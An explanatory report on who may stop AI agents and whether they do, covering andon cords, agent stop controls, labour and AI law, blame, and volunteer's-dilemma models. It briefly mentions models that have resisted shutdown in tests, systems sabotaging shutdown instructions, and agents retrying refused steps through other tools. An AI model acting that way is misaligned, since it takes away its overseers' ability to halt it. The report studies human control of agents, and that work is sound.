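# Distributed Authority to Stop AI Agents and Whether People Use It

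## What stop authority is and how an AI agent is stopped

Stop authority is the recognised right of a person to halt an activity or a machine without first getting permission. Some car workers have had it since at least the 1930s, and in many industries any worker may now halt a task that looks unsafe. Some organisations give their staff a similar right over AI agents. These are AI systems that carry out tasks over several steps, with limited supervision, by taking actions such as running code or issuing refunds.

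Suppose a worker in a contact centre takes calls while an AI agent handles refund requests. A customer rings about a late parcel, and the worker notices that the agent has refunded the order twice. The next caller's account shows the same error, and the agent is still processing requests. The employer's rules might let anyone stop the agent, or they might reserve that decision for a supervisor. The worker also needs a way to stop it, and the screen may have a stop button or only a form for reporting faults. It is harder to predict whether the worker will act, since even someone with permission and a stop button may finish the call and assume that the IT department has noticed.

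In industrial safety, this right usually takes the form of stop-work authority, which lets any worker halt a task they judge unsafe. Stop authority is distributed when many people hold it, including frontline staff, rather than only a manager or a central team. Frontline staff here are the people who work beside an agent or handle its results, as opposed to those who built or bought it. In the contact centre, the case for distribution is that the person on the phone sees the wrong refunds within minutes, while the administrator who controls the agent may learn of them from a report the next day.

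### The andon cord

The best-known example of distributed stop authority is andon, a signal with which a production worker calls for help. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory*, which follows Liker and Meier's *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*, describes a slower and more local process than the popular account, in which any Toyota worker who pulls the andon cord stops the entire factory.

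A worker who notices a problem pulls an overhead cord or presses a button. An alarm sounds, and a lamp shows which station needs help. The line keeps moving toward the next fixed position, the end of one complete work cycle, which gives a team leader roughly 5 to 30 seconds to come and help. If the leader and the worker solve the problem in that time, the leader pulls the cord again, the light returns to green and the line never stops. Otherwise, the line halts at the fixed position, though most pulls end without a halt.

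Even an unsolved problem stops only one segment of the line. Small buffers between the segments, holding no more than about ten minutes of work in total, keep the neighbouring segments supplied for a while.

Toyota delayed the stop to give the supervisor time to help and to keep the work sites in step with one another, according to its 1992 booklet on the production system, which Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* quotes. Stopping at the end of a cycle also means nobody has to leave a part half fitted. At Ford's River Rouge complex, by contrast, pulling the cord stopped the conveyor at once, and a mechanic came only if the stoppage lasted more than two minutes, according to a 1931 book that Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* summarises.

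Toyota's version asks less of the worker than the popular account implies. The worker need only be sure that something is wrong, not that the line should stop. Responding takes a team leader a few seconds, and if nobody comes, the line halts. The AI developer OpenAI has adopted a similar rule for its own agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and the responders must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. As at Toyota, an unresolved alarm leads to a halt, but at OpenAI software raises the alarm and specialists halt the activity, so the rule gives frontline staff no authority to stop an agent.

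Such a rule depends on someone answering. Lean Blog mentions a hospital that sent "stop the line" calls to an email inbox, or to a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail.

### Five ways to stop an agent

An AI agent runs across several systems, so it is harder to see whether it has stopped than it is with an assembly line, which is one physical object. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, separates the model, which only produces output, from the program around it, which turns that output into action. For example, the program issues a refund by using its keys to a payment service to send a request. Perez lists six sites where someone could halt an agent: the model, the interfaces to tools and services, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors those servers use, and the power supply. Different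 firms often control different sites, and a halt at one can leave work running at another.

A contact-centre worker cannot access most of those sites. In practice, the worker or a supervisor has controls that differ in how much they halt.

The narrowest way to stop an agent is to refuse a single action. Many agents show an approval prompt, which asks a person for permission before a sensitive step, and the worker can decline. If the step is a refund, that refund should then not go out. But the agent carries on with every other case, and its program may retry the same step or reach the same result through another tool. Refunds paid before the refusal are not reversed. To handle a refusal properly, the program has to record it, and a person has to take over the customer's case. A refusal also works only if the agent waits for the answer before acting. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six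 widely used frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, and found none whose stop controls reliably held actions back.

Interrupting a task is different because the agent has not asked for anything. The worker sees the task going wrong and presses stop. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a technical account of the programs that surround models, says that once the program accepts the stop, it should start no new tools, send no new requests to the model, withdraw any open approval prompts, and halt any helper agents the main agent has started. The model should later receive an accurate account of what happened. The same work records a case in which a stop closed an open approval prompt and reached the model as "denied, do not retry". An agent that receives such a message could conclude that a person had permanently rejected a refund when nobody had.

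Work already under way is harder to stop. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing faults in groups of agents, compares the stop controls of several frameworks and finds that most rely on the running task to detect the stop request and quit. Only killing a process forces it to stop. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, for instance, agents that have already received a message finish processing it. An interruption in the contact centre may therefore come after the payment service has accepted a refund but before the agent has recorded it on the customer's account. Someone then has to compare the two records, or the next agent to open the case may issue the refund again.

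Pausing the workflow stops the whole refund process rather than a single task. Many workplace agents start automatically when something happens, such as an email arriving, so the pause has to cover these triggers as well as the tasks already running. Otherwise, the next email starts another task. Requests pile up during the pause, so staff need to store them and handle urgent cases by hand. Other systems may also keep using the agent's earlier mistakes, such as a monthly report that already includes the false refunds. *Airlock* finds no framework control that traces who has used a bad output. How long a pause is tolerable depends on the work. *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* (Anthony, 2026) reports that the software company ServiceNow treats containment as a graduated response that takes into account the business process the agent supports.

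An administrator can also withdraw the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let its program use an account or a service. The model can still produce output and the program can still run, but the payment service rejects new requests. In the identity company Okta's product, an administrator must manually disable three things: the agent's record, the linked application and the server that issues its access tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but those it already holds keep working until they expire, unless the administrator revokes them separately. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) explains that cancelling a named token does not cover actions that a service has already accepted under it, or the sub-agents and triggers that derive from it. To withdraw access thoroughly, the administrator has to find and close each of these too.

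A related control cuts the agent off from its model. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes a quarantine that blocks one agent's access to every model connection on which the company has installed the control. An operator can lift the quarantine in seconds, so a false alarm does little harm, and the log records who acted and when. But the instructions require an account with several administrative permissions, which few people who answer customers' calls are likely to have.

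The widest stop shuts down every copy of the agent. A company may run dozens of copies, and if they share a faulty instruction, there is good reason to halt them all. But if a worker uses this stop after seeing two bad refunds, it also ends whatever the agent was doing correctly for other customers. Sometimes no narrower stop is available. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. Four had no documented stop although they act autonomously, and on some business platforms the only choice was to stop all agents or withdraw the deployment. The survey relied largely on public information, so some agents may have a stop control it did not find, but a worker who cannot find the control cannot use it either.

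### What a halt leaves behind

Stopping an agent, at any scope, does not undo the messages it has sent, the payments it has made to customers or the records it has changed. That takes a separate operation, rollback, which *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines as a return to an earlier checkpoint together with compensating actions for whatever the agent has already committed. The compensating action for a double refund is to charge the customer again, which is possible but unwelcome, while no compensating action exists for an email that contained someone's private details.

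The aim of a good stop is therefore a safe state, in which the halted system does no further harm and people can pick up its unfinished work. The European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems can "come to a halt in a safe state", but, as Perez points out, the Act does not define the term. Perez's account of the Lac-Mégantic disaster shows what can happen when a stopped system is not in a safe state. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train of crude oil for the night on a slope above the Quebec town, using both hand brakes and air brakes to hold it. After a fire broke out in the locomotive, firefighters cut its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With no engine running, the air brakes slowly lost pressure. Nobody had made sure that the hand brakes alone would hold the train, and it rolled into the town, killing forty-seven people.

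Bringing the refund agent to a safe state also takes work. No payment should be left half made, no trigger should be waiting to restart the agent, and the log should show which customers it had reached. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda by more than 100 contributors, gives a similar list for retiring an agent permanently, including ending its background tasks and preserving evidence for an audit. It leaves the method to future research.

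Someone also has to decide when a stopped agent may resume work. The right to make that decision is restart authority, and it need not belong to the person who stopped the agent. A company could let any call handler stop the refund agent but let only a supervisor restart it.

### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that talk of kill switches obscures most of what makes a stop work. Stopping is a practice that needs rules as well as a button, and those rules must settle what a person can stop, who may stop it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. Perez compares these rules for an escalator, a process plant such as a refinery, a railway and an AI agent.

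| | What can a person stop? | Who may stop it? | On what evidence? | Whose knowledge counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The whole machine, immediately and in general safely | Anyone present | A hazard in plain view | Any bystander's |
| Process plant | The process, in stages; an abrupt halt is itself dangerous | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Thresholds in technical standards and licences | That of certified experts and officials |
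| Railway | A train, in coordination with the rest of the network | Passengers can raise the alarm; drivers and controllers can also trigger a stop, and they check passengers' alarms | Triggers in the rulebook for each role | That of passengers and of railway staff |
| AI agent | Parts of the system; effects elsewhere persist | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Largely the firm's own judgement, on evidence that the system can corrupt | Fragments that developer, deployer and user each hold |

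Cutting the power to an industrial plant can let heat, pressure and reactive material escape, so operators shut it down in a set order. A stopped train is an obstacle to the one behind it, so the passenger alarm on modern carriages applies the brakes only when the train is at a platform. Between stations, the alarm alerts the driver, who decides where to stop.

A message can fail even when the equipment works. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled an Underground carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response and could not tell whether the alarm had reached anyone. They could not open the doors, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. An unanswered andon call, by contrast, still stops the line, and the worker can see that it has stopped.

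In Perez's view, agents combine the difficulties of the plant and the railway and add one that no earlier machine had, because some models have resisted shutdown in tests. Perez concludes that a stop has to rest on controls the agent cannot alter.

The last row of the table describes agents in general and only partly fits the contact centre. Two identical refunds on one account are about as visible as a coat caught in an escalator, and a call handler can recognise them without knowing machine learning, so the two cases are similar in evidence and knowledge. They differ in what a person can stop and who may stop it, but an employer can change much of both. The employer also controls the agent's access to the payment service, so it can end the refunds without help from the model's developer. If an agent's errors appeared only as a statistical pattern across thousands of cases, however, no single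 worker would see anything worth stopping.

### Having the right, having the means and using them

An escalator accident also shows that people may not use a stop button even when they have the right to press it. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Anyone present had the right to press the stop button, which was marked and within reach. Perez recounts that riders passed for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee pressed it. McCluskey died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes. The campaign may have helped, but so may the publicity about the death,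 and two incidents are too few to separate their effects.

The right to stop an AI agent, a working means of stopping it and actual use can each exist without the others. A company might tell all its staff that they may halt the refund agent, while its software reserves the control for administrators, so other staff have no means of exercising their right. Or every screen might have a stop button that staff may press only with a supervisor's approval, so they have the means but no right to use it on their own. Laws and company policies establish the right, and software tests establish the means, but establishing use requires counting what people do.

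Counting stops is not enough either. The usage rate is the number of stops divided by the number of occasions on which a stop was warranted:

usage rate = stops ÷ warranted occasions

Aviation is a rare case with counts of both the stops and the situations that called for one. An approach to landing is unstable when it falls outside limits such as those for speed and height, and the pilot is then supposed to break off and go around. Analysts can count unstable approaches whether or not the pilot does so, and only about 3% end in a go-around, according to research that Perez cites. Factory figures rarely include the number of problems that called for a stop. Lean Blog contrasts about 2,000 andon pulls a week at a Toyota plant with two at a Ford plant, and infers that Ford's workers were holding back. A thousandfold difference in problems is hard to believe, but nobody reports how many problems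 either plant had, so the share that led to a pull is unknown.

A usage rate needs to be reported with the number of false stops, meaning stops that turn out to have been unnecessary, because the rate includes them. Suppose staff stop the refund agent 12 times in a month and 3 of these stops are false. If an audit finds 300 occasions that warranted a stop, the usage rate is 12 ÷ 300, or 4%, and staff caught 9 of the 300. If the audit finds only 12 such occasions, the usage rate is 100%, even though staff missed 3 of them.

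The audit's reviewers have to look at cases in which nobody stopped the agent, or they will find only the problems that staff had already found. They must decide whether a hundred wrong refunds from a single fault count as one occasion or a hundred. They also need to judge each case by what a worker could have seen at the time, since many errors are visible only in hindsight. The term "missed stop" covers only occasions when a stop was both warranted and available, so it excludes those on which the worker had no stop button. Including them in the denominator would make staff look reluctant to stop the agent when they had no means of doing so.

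## What laws and company policies grant

Most laws that let workers stop work concern physical danger, such as a gas leak or a missing guard rail, so a call handler who halts an AI agent that issues refunds may have less legal backing than a rigger who halts a crane lift. The gap depends on the country and industry, because existing rights differ in who holds them, how much the holder can stop, and what happens to people who use them.

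### Three rights over dangerous work

| | US right to refuse | US offshore stop-work authority | Swedish safety representative's stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stop? | Any covered employee | Everyone working on the facility, including contractors | Safety representatives |
| On what belief? | A good-faith and reasonable belief in a real danger of death or serious injury, too urgent for an inspection | Imminent risk of death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm | Immediate and serious danger to life or health |
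| What stops? | The employee's own task | The dangerous work, whoever is doing it | The dangerous work, whoever is doing it |
| Who restarts? | The employer, which never had to halt the work for others | The person with ultimate authority over work on the facility | Employer and representative by agreement, or the national authority if they disagree |
| What protection follows? | No retaliation, if the refusal met every condition | Procedures must let people stop "without fear of reprisal" | Nobody may hinder representatives in their duties, and they owe no damages for a stop |

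In the United States, an employer may ordinarily discipline someone who refuses normal work because of an alleged hazard, under the federal regulation 29 CFR 1977.12 (reproduced in J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *Exercise of any right afforded by the Act*). The regulation makes an exception for a worker whose only alternative is to risk death or serious injury. *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, a guide from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, adds that the worker must, where possible, have first asked the employer to remove the danger. The worker must also sincerely believe that the danger exists, and a reasonable person would have to agree.

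The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the regulation in 1980, siding with two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory. They had refused to step onto a wire screen high above the floor, less than two weeks after a colleague fell through it and died, and their foreman sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift. But the Court noted that the regulation does not let workers order a repair or clear other people from the area, and that anyone who relies on it risks dismissal if a court later finds the refusal unreasonable.

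Offshore oil and gas workers in US waters have had a much stronger right since 2013. Under the federal regulation 30 CFR 250.1930, each operator's safety programme must give all personnel the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger. Anyone who receives a notice to stop must comply immediately, so a new contractor can halt a senior driller's task. The person in charge of the job must then make sure that it stops in an orderly and safe way. Work resumes only when the person with "ultimate work authority" decides that the danger has passed, and that decision must be recorded in writing. Everyone on the facility must know who holds this authority.

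The same rule requires operators to teach this right to all new personnel, include it in every written job safety analysis and review it at every safety meeting. The section promises freedom from reprisal but provides no remedy if a supervisor punishes a worker anyway.

Sweden gives the power to fewer people and places stricter duties on the employer. The Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives* describes the procedure. A safety representative, usually appointed by the local trade union, tells the employer that the work is suspended and why, and keeps a written record. If the employer agrees that the danger is serious and immediate, it fixes the problem, and work resumes once the representative accepts that it is safe. If the employer disagrees, it must call the authority, which normally inspects the workplace the same day or the next. The authority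 then prohibits the work or lets it resume, and either side can appeal to a court within three weeks.

When someone stops work in Sweden, it stays halted while an official decides who was right, but an American who refuses a task may lose pay or a job first and argue about it afterwards.

### Would these rights cover someone who stops software?

The three laws don't distinguish between danger from a machine and danger from a computer program. Suppose an agent in a warehouse sends forklifts through an aisle where people are working. An American worker could refuse to enter the aisle, if the other conditions hold, and a Swedish safety representative could halt the operation. But the refund agent costs customers and the employer money without endangering anyone's life or health, so none of the three rights applies.

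A harder case is an agent that answers a pharmacy's calls and gives some callers the wrong dose. A caller could die, so the harm is serious enough for all three laws, but the call handler who notices the error is not in danger. The American regulation, which Garrahan (2016) quotes for the government's investigators in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, protects a worker who refuses "to expose himself" to the danger. That wording does not describe a call handler who halts the agent to protect callers.

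The answer is probably the same under Swedish law. The Swedish Work Environment Authority first describes the power as covering a threat to "someone's life or health", which might include a caller, but then explains that the person at risk may be an employee or a hired worker. The representative also has to tell the employer that employees are in danger. The underlying law is meant to prevent occupational illness and accidents and to secure a good work environment, according to *The Swedish Work Environment Act*, an English translation on lagstiftning.codeberg.page. A representative who stopped the agent only to protect callers would probably be going beyond what the power is meant for.

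The offshore rule has the broadest wording. It covers any workplace condition or activity that could cause death or serious physical harm, without specifying who must be at risk, and it also covers harm to the environment. An offshore worker could presumably use it to halt an agent about to open the wrong valve. The rule applies only offshore, so it does not cover the pharmacy, which has no equivalent rule.

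Some American laws protect workers who refuse a task to keep other people safe. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks* collects the refusal rules in several statutes, including the Seaman's Protection Act. That law protects a seaman who refuses duties that could reasonably be expected to seriously injure the seaman, other seamen or the public. A legislature could use similar wording for people who work beside AI agents. It would help the pharmacy's call handler only if it also covered halting the agent, since a refusal to take part would leave the agent talking to callers. Wording limited to serious injury would not cover wrong refunds or leaked personal details.

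For most of the harm an office agent is likely to do, a worker's right to stop the agent therefore has to come from AI law or the employer.

### What AI law adds

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving a particular person the power to stop a running system. Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must build it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them (European Commission, *Article 26*).

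An employer could meet these requirements by making every call handler an overseer or by appointing one manager for the whole centre. If it appointed only the manager, the Act would give the other staff no rights, even if they were the first to see the errors.

Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend its use of a high-risk system, and to inform the authorities and the provider or distributor, if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions for use. A call handler's complaint might give it that reason. The deployer still makes the decision, and Perez criticises the Act for letting it judge its own case using instructions that the provider wrote.

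These duties do not apply yet. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, publishes, set two starting dates for Articles 14 and 26:

- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's summary, gives recruitment and credit scoring as examples.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that certain EU safety laws already regulate, such as toys and medical devices.

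The Act's requirements do not apply to systems already in use before the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly. A company that installs a recruitment agent in mid-2027 and makes no significant change to its design may therefore never have to give anyone a stop button. However, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The amendments also move machinery to a list of products to which neither article directly applies, so machinery law remains the main source of rules on stop buttons for factory robots.

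A refund agent is unlikely to be high-risk, because refunding parcels is not among the uses listed in Annex III. If the same software also ranked job applicants, the Act could require a stop button for that part of its work.

Binding rules are scarce outside Europe too. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company frameworks on AI and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping it.

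| Binding instrument | Who may or must act | What they can halt |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Overseers whom the deployer assigns; the deployer; regulators | The running system; the deployer's own use; sale and supply |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Heads of central government agencies | A system that threatens imminent harm to life or body |
| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | The science minister, after an investigation | An operator's breach of its safety duties |
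| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers and providers; state agencies | A system, after a serious incident |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Providers; regulators | Illegal content; the service |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Providers; regulators | The service, for instance after a major security threat |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Providers; public lawyers, through the courts | A licence to use a system that someone has altered so that it can no longer label its output |

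Of the seven laws, only the EU's can give frontline staff a role, and only if their employer chooses to. The other six address companies and officials. Perez also finds that three of the seven (the EU's, Vietnam's and the older Korean act) provide a way to stop a system in operation. The rest mostly provide for suspending a service or ending someone's permission to use it.

Perez's count of seven covers only instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI. It leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, including labour law like Sweden's, which workers might also rely on. Even so, the comparison shows that the offshore rule starts with the person who sees the danger, while AI law has mostly focused on which company or agency to hold responsible. In Perez's view, AI law excludes bystanders' knowledge as grounds for a stop.

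The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill now before the US Congress, takes the same approach. It would make large AI companies maintain the technical ability to stop their systems from producing output, cut off users and shut the systems down. It would apply to systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power and which earned at least $500 million in the previous year. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to use these controls. Such incidents include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

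The bill gives no role to workers at the AI company or at the businesses that use its models. A refund error would almost certainly fall far below its thresholds. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July and that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

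According to Perez, California and Connecticut forbid developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. These laws cover reports to a superior or to the authorities, but they don't give employees permission to stop the system. They also don't cover the staff of a contact centre that only uses a model.

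### What companies promise

An employer can immediately grant more authority to stop AI agents than the law requires, but the best-known AI company policies deal mainly with what the developer itself will do. Perez finds that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commit the companies to delaying or halting development in some circumstances, and that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for withholding a model from release. None of the three contains a commitment about stopping a model that customers are already using.

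Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 goes somewhat further by requiring development teams to make sure that the people overseeing a system can understand when and how to interrupt it. Teams must also describe how they would turn features off and how long the change would take to reach every user. Perez notes that these requirements depend on there being a way to stop the system but don't oblige anyone to build one.

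Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct sets rules for its models' behavior. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The code does not specify who should have the authority to shut them down. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

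In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026). He also said an authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task. A company could follow this advice by authorising every call handler or by authorising only two people in the IT department.

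A talk by the research firm Gartner attributed a "one-vote veto" to a company called Luyan Industries. The phrase sounds more like a right for individual staff, but the account is uncorroborated, so it is weak evidence that the policy exists.

A company can also withdraw its policy whenever it wants. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss a worker for any reason that the law does not forbid. If a call handler stops the agent under a company policy and the stop proves to be an expensive mistake, a manager may then read the policy more narrowly than the handler did. The worker may have no way to enforce the policy unless a contract or statute backs it.

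### Does a right to stop shift the blame?

Some people who want safer AI are wary of giving frontline staff the authority to stop it, because staff who have that authority can later be blamed for not using it. The offshore rule, for example, grants all personnel "the responsibility and authority" to stop dangerous work. This lets a crew act before an accident, but if one happens, the employer may cite the crew's responsibility to blame them for carrying on.

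Madeleine Clare Elish named the wider problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, despite having had little control over the system, shielding the technology and the company behind it. Elish's cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' mistakes, although automation had shaped what they could see and do.

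The same thing could happen in the contact centre. Suppose the employer announces that anyone may stop the refund agent, and on a busy afternoon the agent refunds four hundred orders twice. The log shows that eleven call handlers opened affected accounts, each for perhaps a minute while talking to a customer. None of them chose the agent, wrote its instructions or decided that it could issue refunds without a daily limit. Before the announcement, they could have said that stopping it was not their job. Now a manager can ask why they didn't press the button, and the missing limit gets less attention. A stop button also costs less than repairing the agent, so an employer may be tempted to add the button instead of making the repair.

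Trade unions' answer to this is to bargain over the terms of the right. A collective agreement can let staff stop an agent without giving them a general duty to monitor it, and can protect them from discipline for a good-faith stop, even if it proves unnecessary. It can also leave responsibility for the agent's errors with the employer. On this view, the right is dangerous when management writes it alone and interprets it after something has gone wrong.

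Swedish law shows that such terms are workable, at least for physical danger. It gives the power to stop work to a representative rather than to whoever is on shift. lagstiftning.codeberg.page's *Section 10 of The Swedish Work Environment Act* bars anyone from hindering representatives in their duties, and another section of the Act frees them from liability for damage that a stop causes. The employer still has to fix the hazard. However, a representative may be in another building when an agent starts issuing wrong refunds, and the call handler who sees them has no power to stop it.

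A contractual right to refuse work depends on the agreement's terms and how well they are enforced. OSHA warns that it cannot enforce union contracts that give employees this right, so an American worker would usually depend on the union's own grievance procedure. Workers without a union would not have that procedure. The usual promise of no reprisal also protects only people who stop work. The offshore rule and the American right to refuse both take this form, and neither protects a worker who reasonably failed to notice a problem or judged that it could wait.

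The objection is strongest on that omission, which a bargained right can fix. An agreement could protect workers who make an honest mistake, whether they stop the agent unnecessarily or fail to stop it when they should, while still letting the employer discipline someone who knowingly let it pay out wrong refunds all afternoon. The objection therefore counts heavily against a bare announcement that anyone may press stop, but much less against a right with these protections in writing.

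## Models of when people stop: personal cost, group size and false alarms

An agreement that protects workers who stop an agent unnecessarily reduces what they personally stand to lose from a false alarm. A simple decision rule shows how much this can affect a worker's decision to stop the agent, even if the worker wants to prevent harm.

### One worker's decision

Suppose the call handler has seen a double refund and thinks the probability that the agent is doing harm is p. If it is, stopping it brings the handler a benefit b, such as fewer angry callers or the satisfaction of having helped. Any stop takes an amount c of time and trouble, because the handler has to break off a call and explain what happened. A false stop adds a penalty r, such as a supervisor's displeasure or teasing from colleagues.

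If doing nothing is worth zero, stopping is worth on average

p × b − c − (1 − p) × r

The handler gains by stopping whenever this is above zero, which gives the rule

stop when p > (c + r) ÷ (b + r)

Let b be 10 and c be 1, in whatever units the handler cares about. If a false stop carries no penalty, r is 0 and the threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. If r is 10, the threshold rises to 11 ÷ 20, or 55%, so the same handler, with the same concern for customers, waits until a fault is more likely than not.

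The employer, by contrast, loses H if the fault continues and K whenever someone stops the agent, rightly or wrongly. If a stop prevents the whole loss of H, the employer wants one when p × H is greater than K, or p > K ÷ H. For example, if pausing refunds costs £50 in delayed cases and an unchecked fault would cost £5,000, the employer's threshold is 1%.

A gap remains even when nobody punishes false stops, because the handler goes to the trouble of stopping but receives only a small part of what the stop saves. Removing the penalty lowers the handler's threshold from 55% to 10%. To lower it to 1%, the employer would also have to make stopping a tenth as much trouble, or make a correct stop worth ten times as much to the handler.

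In practice, the gap may delay a stop. Suppose one double refund puts the probability of a fault at 5%, a second raises it to 40% and a third to 80%. The employer would want the agent stopped after the first. A handler who expects no penalty would stop it after the second, and one who expects a penalty would wait for the third.

Because the employer's threshold is low, most stops made near it will be false. At exactly 1%, a hundred stops cost £5,000 and prevent one loss of £5,000, so the employer breaks even although 99 of the stops were unnecessary. If a manager sees those 99 and tells staff to be more careful, this raises r, and staff will wait longer than the employer's figures justify.

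Punishing missed stops is a poor way to offset r, the penalty for a false stop. If a worker who knowingly lets a real fault continue receives a penalty m, the threshold becomes (c + r) ÷ (b + m + r). If r is 10, m must be 90 to return the threshold to 10%. Such a penalty also gives workers a reason not to look too closely at what the agent is doing.

The scope of the stop also matters because it changes K. If the only available control shuts down every copy of the agent, at a cost of £2,500, the employer's own threshold rises to 50%, so the employer would want a handler to hesitate at 40%.

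### When several people see the same fault

The rule so far assumes that only the handler can act. If colleagues can see the same fault, each may prefer that someone else stop the agent. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modelled this kind of situation as a game in which one volunteer is enough to secure a benefit for everyone, and everyone loses if nobody volunteers.

Suppose N people all know that the agent is faulty, so no stop can be a false alarm. Everyone gains b if at least one person stops it, and each person who stops it loses c, which is less than b. A handler would then stop the agent if sure that nobody else would, but not if sure that somebody else would. When nobody can tell who will act, the game has an equilibrium in which each person acts with some probability q and expects to do equally well by acting or not.

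Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, gives the calculation. A handler who stops the agent gets b − c for certain. A handler who leaves it running gets b only if at least one of the other N − 1 people acts, so at the balance point

b − c = b × [1 − (1 − q)^(N−1)]

which simplifies to

(1 − q)^(N−1) = c/b

The left-hand side is the probability that all the others hold back. For nobody at all to act, the handler must hold back as well, which gives

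chance that nobody acts = (1 − q)^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If a stop costs a fifth of what it is worth to each person, c/b is 0.2 and the model predicts the following.

| People who see the fault | Chance that each one stops the agent | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

In a larger group, each person is less likely to act. Surprisingly, the group as a whole is also less likely to act, even though it contains more people who could. At the balance point, the chance that all of a handler's colleagues hold back equals c/b, here 20%, whatever the group's size. The chance that nobody acts is that 20% multiplied by the chance that the handler holds back too. Since each handler is more likely to hold back in a larger group, the chance that nobody acts rises with group size, approaching but never exceeding 20%.

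The game also has solutions in which exactly one person acts and everyone else relies on that person. These require some way of settling who acts. On an assembly line this is usually obvious, because the fault is at somebody's station. Fifty call handlers who share one refund agent have no such cue unless their employer provides one.

The prediction also depends on how the cost changes when several people act. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) assumes that the cost of volunteering falls steeply as more people volunteer. Under that assumption, a larger group can be more likely to produce a volunteer if the cost is low enough to begin with. This could apply to a stop button if a manager is less likely to blame five people for pressing it than one.

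### Tests of the group-size prediction

Experiments broadly support the prediction about individuals and contradict the one about groups. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had people play the game repeatedly in groups of 2 to 12. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but outcomes in which nobody volunteered became rarer as groups grew. The researchers could explain this by assuming that people's choices are partly random. In a large group, a few people who volunteer against a strict calculation of their own interest are enough to secure the benefit for everyone else.

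Kopányi-Peuker tested much larger groups, with 648 people who each made a single decision. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. Among groups of three, 67% had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41% at the higher. Every group of 15 or more had a volunteer. For groups of about 100, the theory predicts that nobody will volunteer roughly half the time at the lower cost and 80% of the time at the higher, but around a fifth of the members volunteered at each cost. There was only one group of that size at each cost, so the groups' success is weak evidence. The individual rate is more convincing because it comes from nearly 200 decisions.

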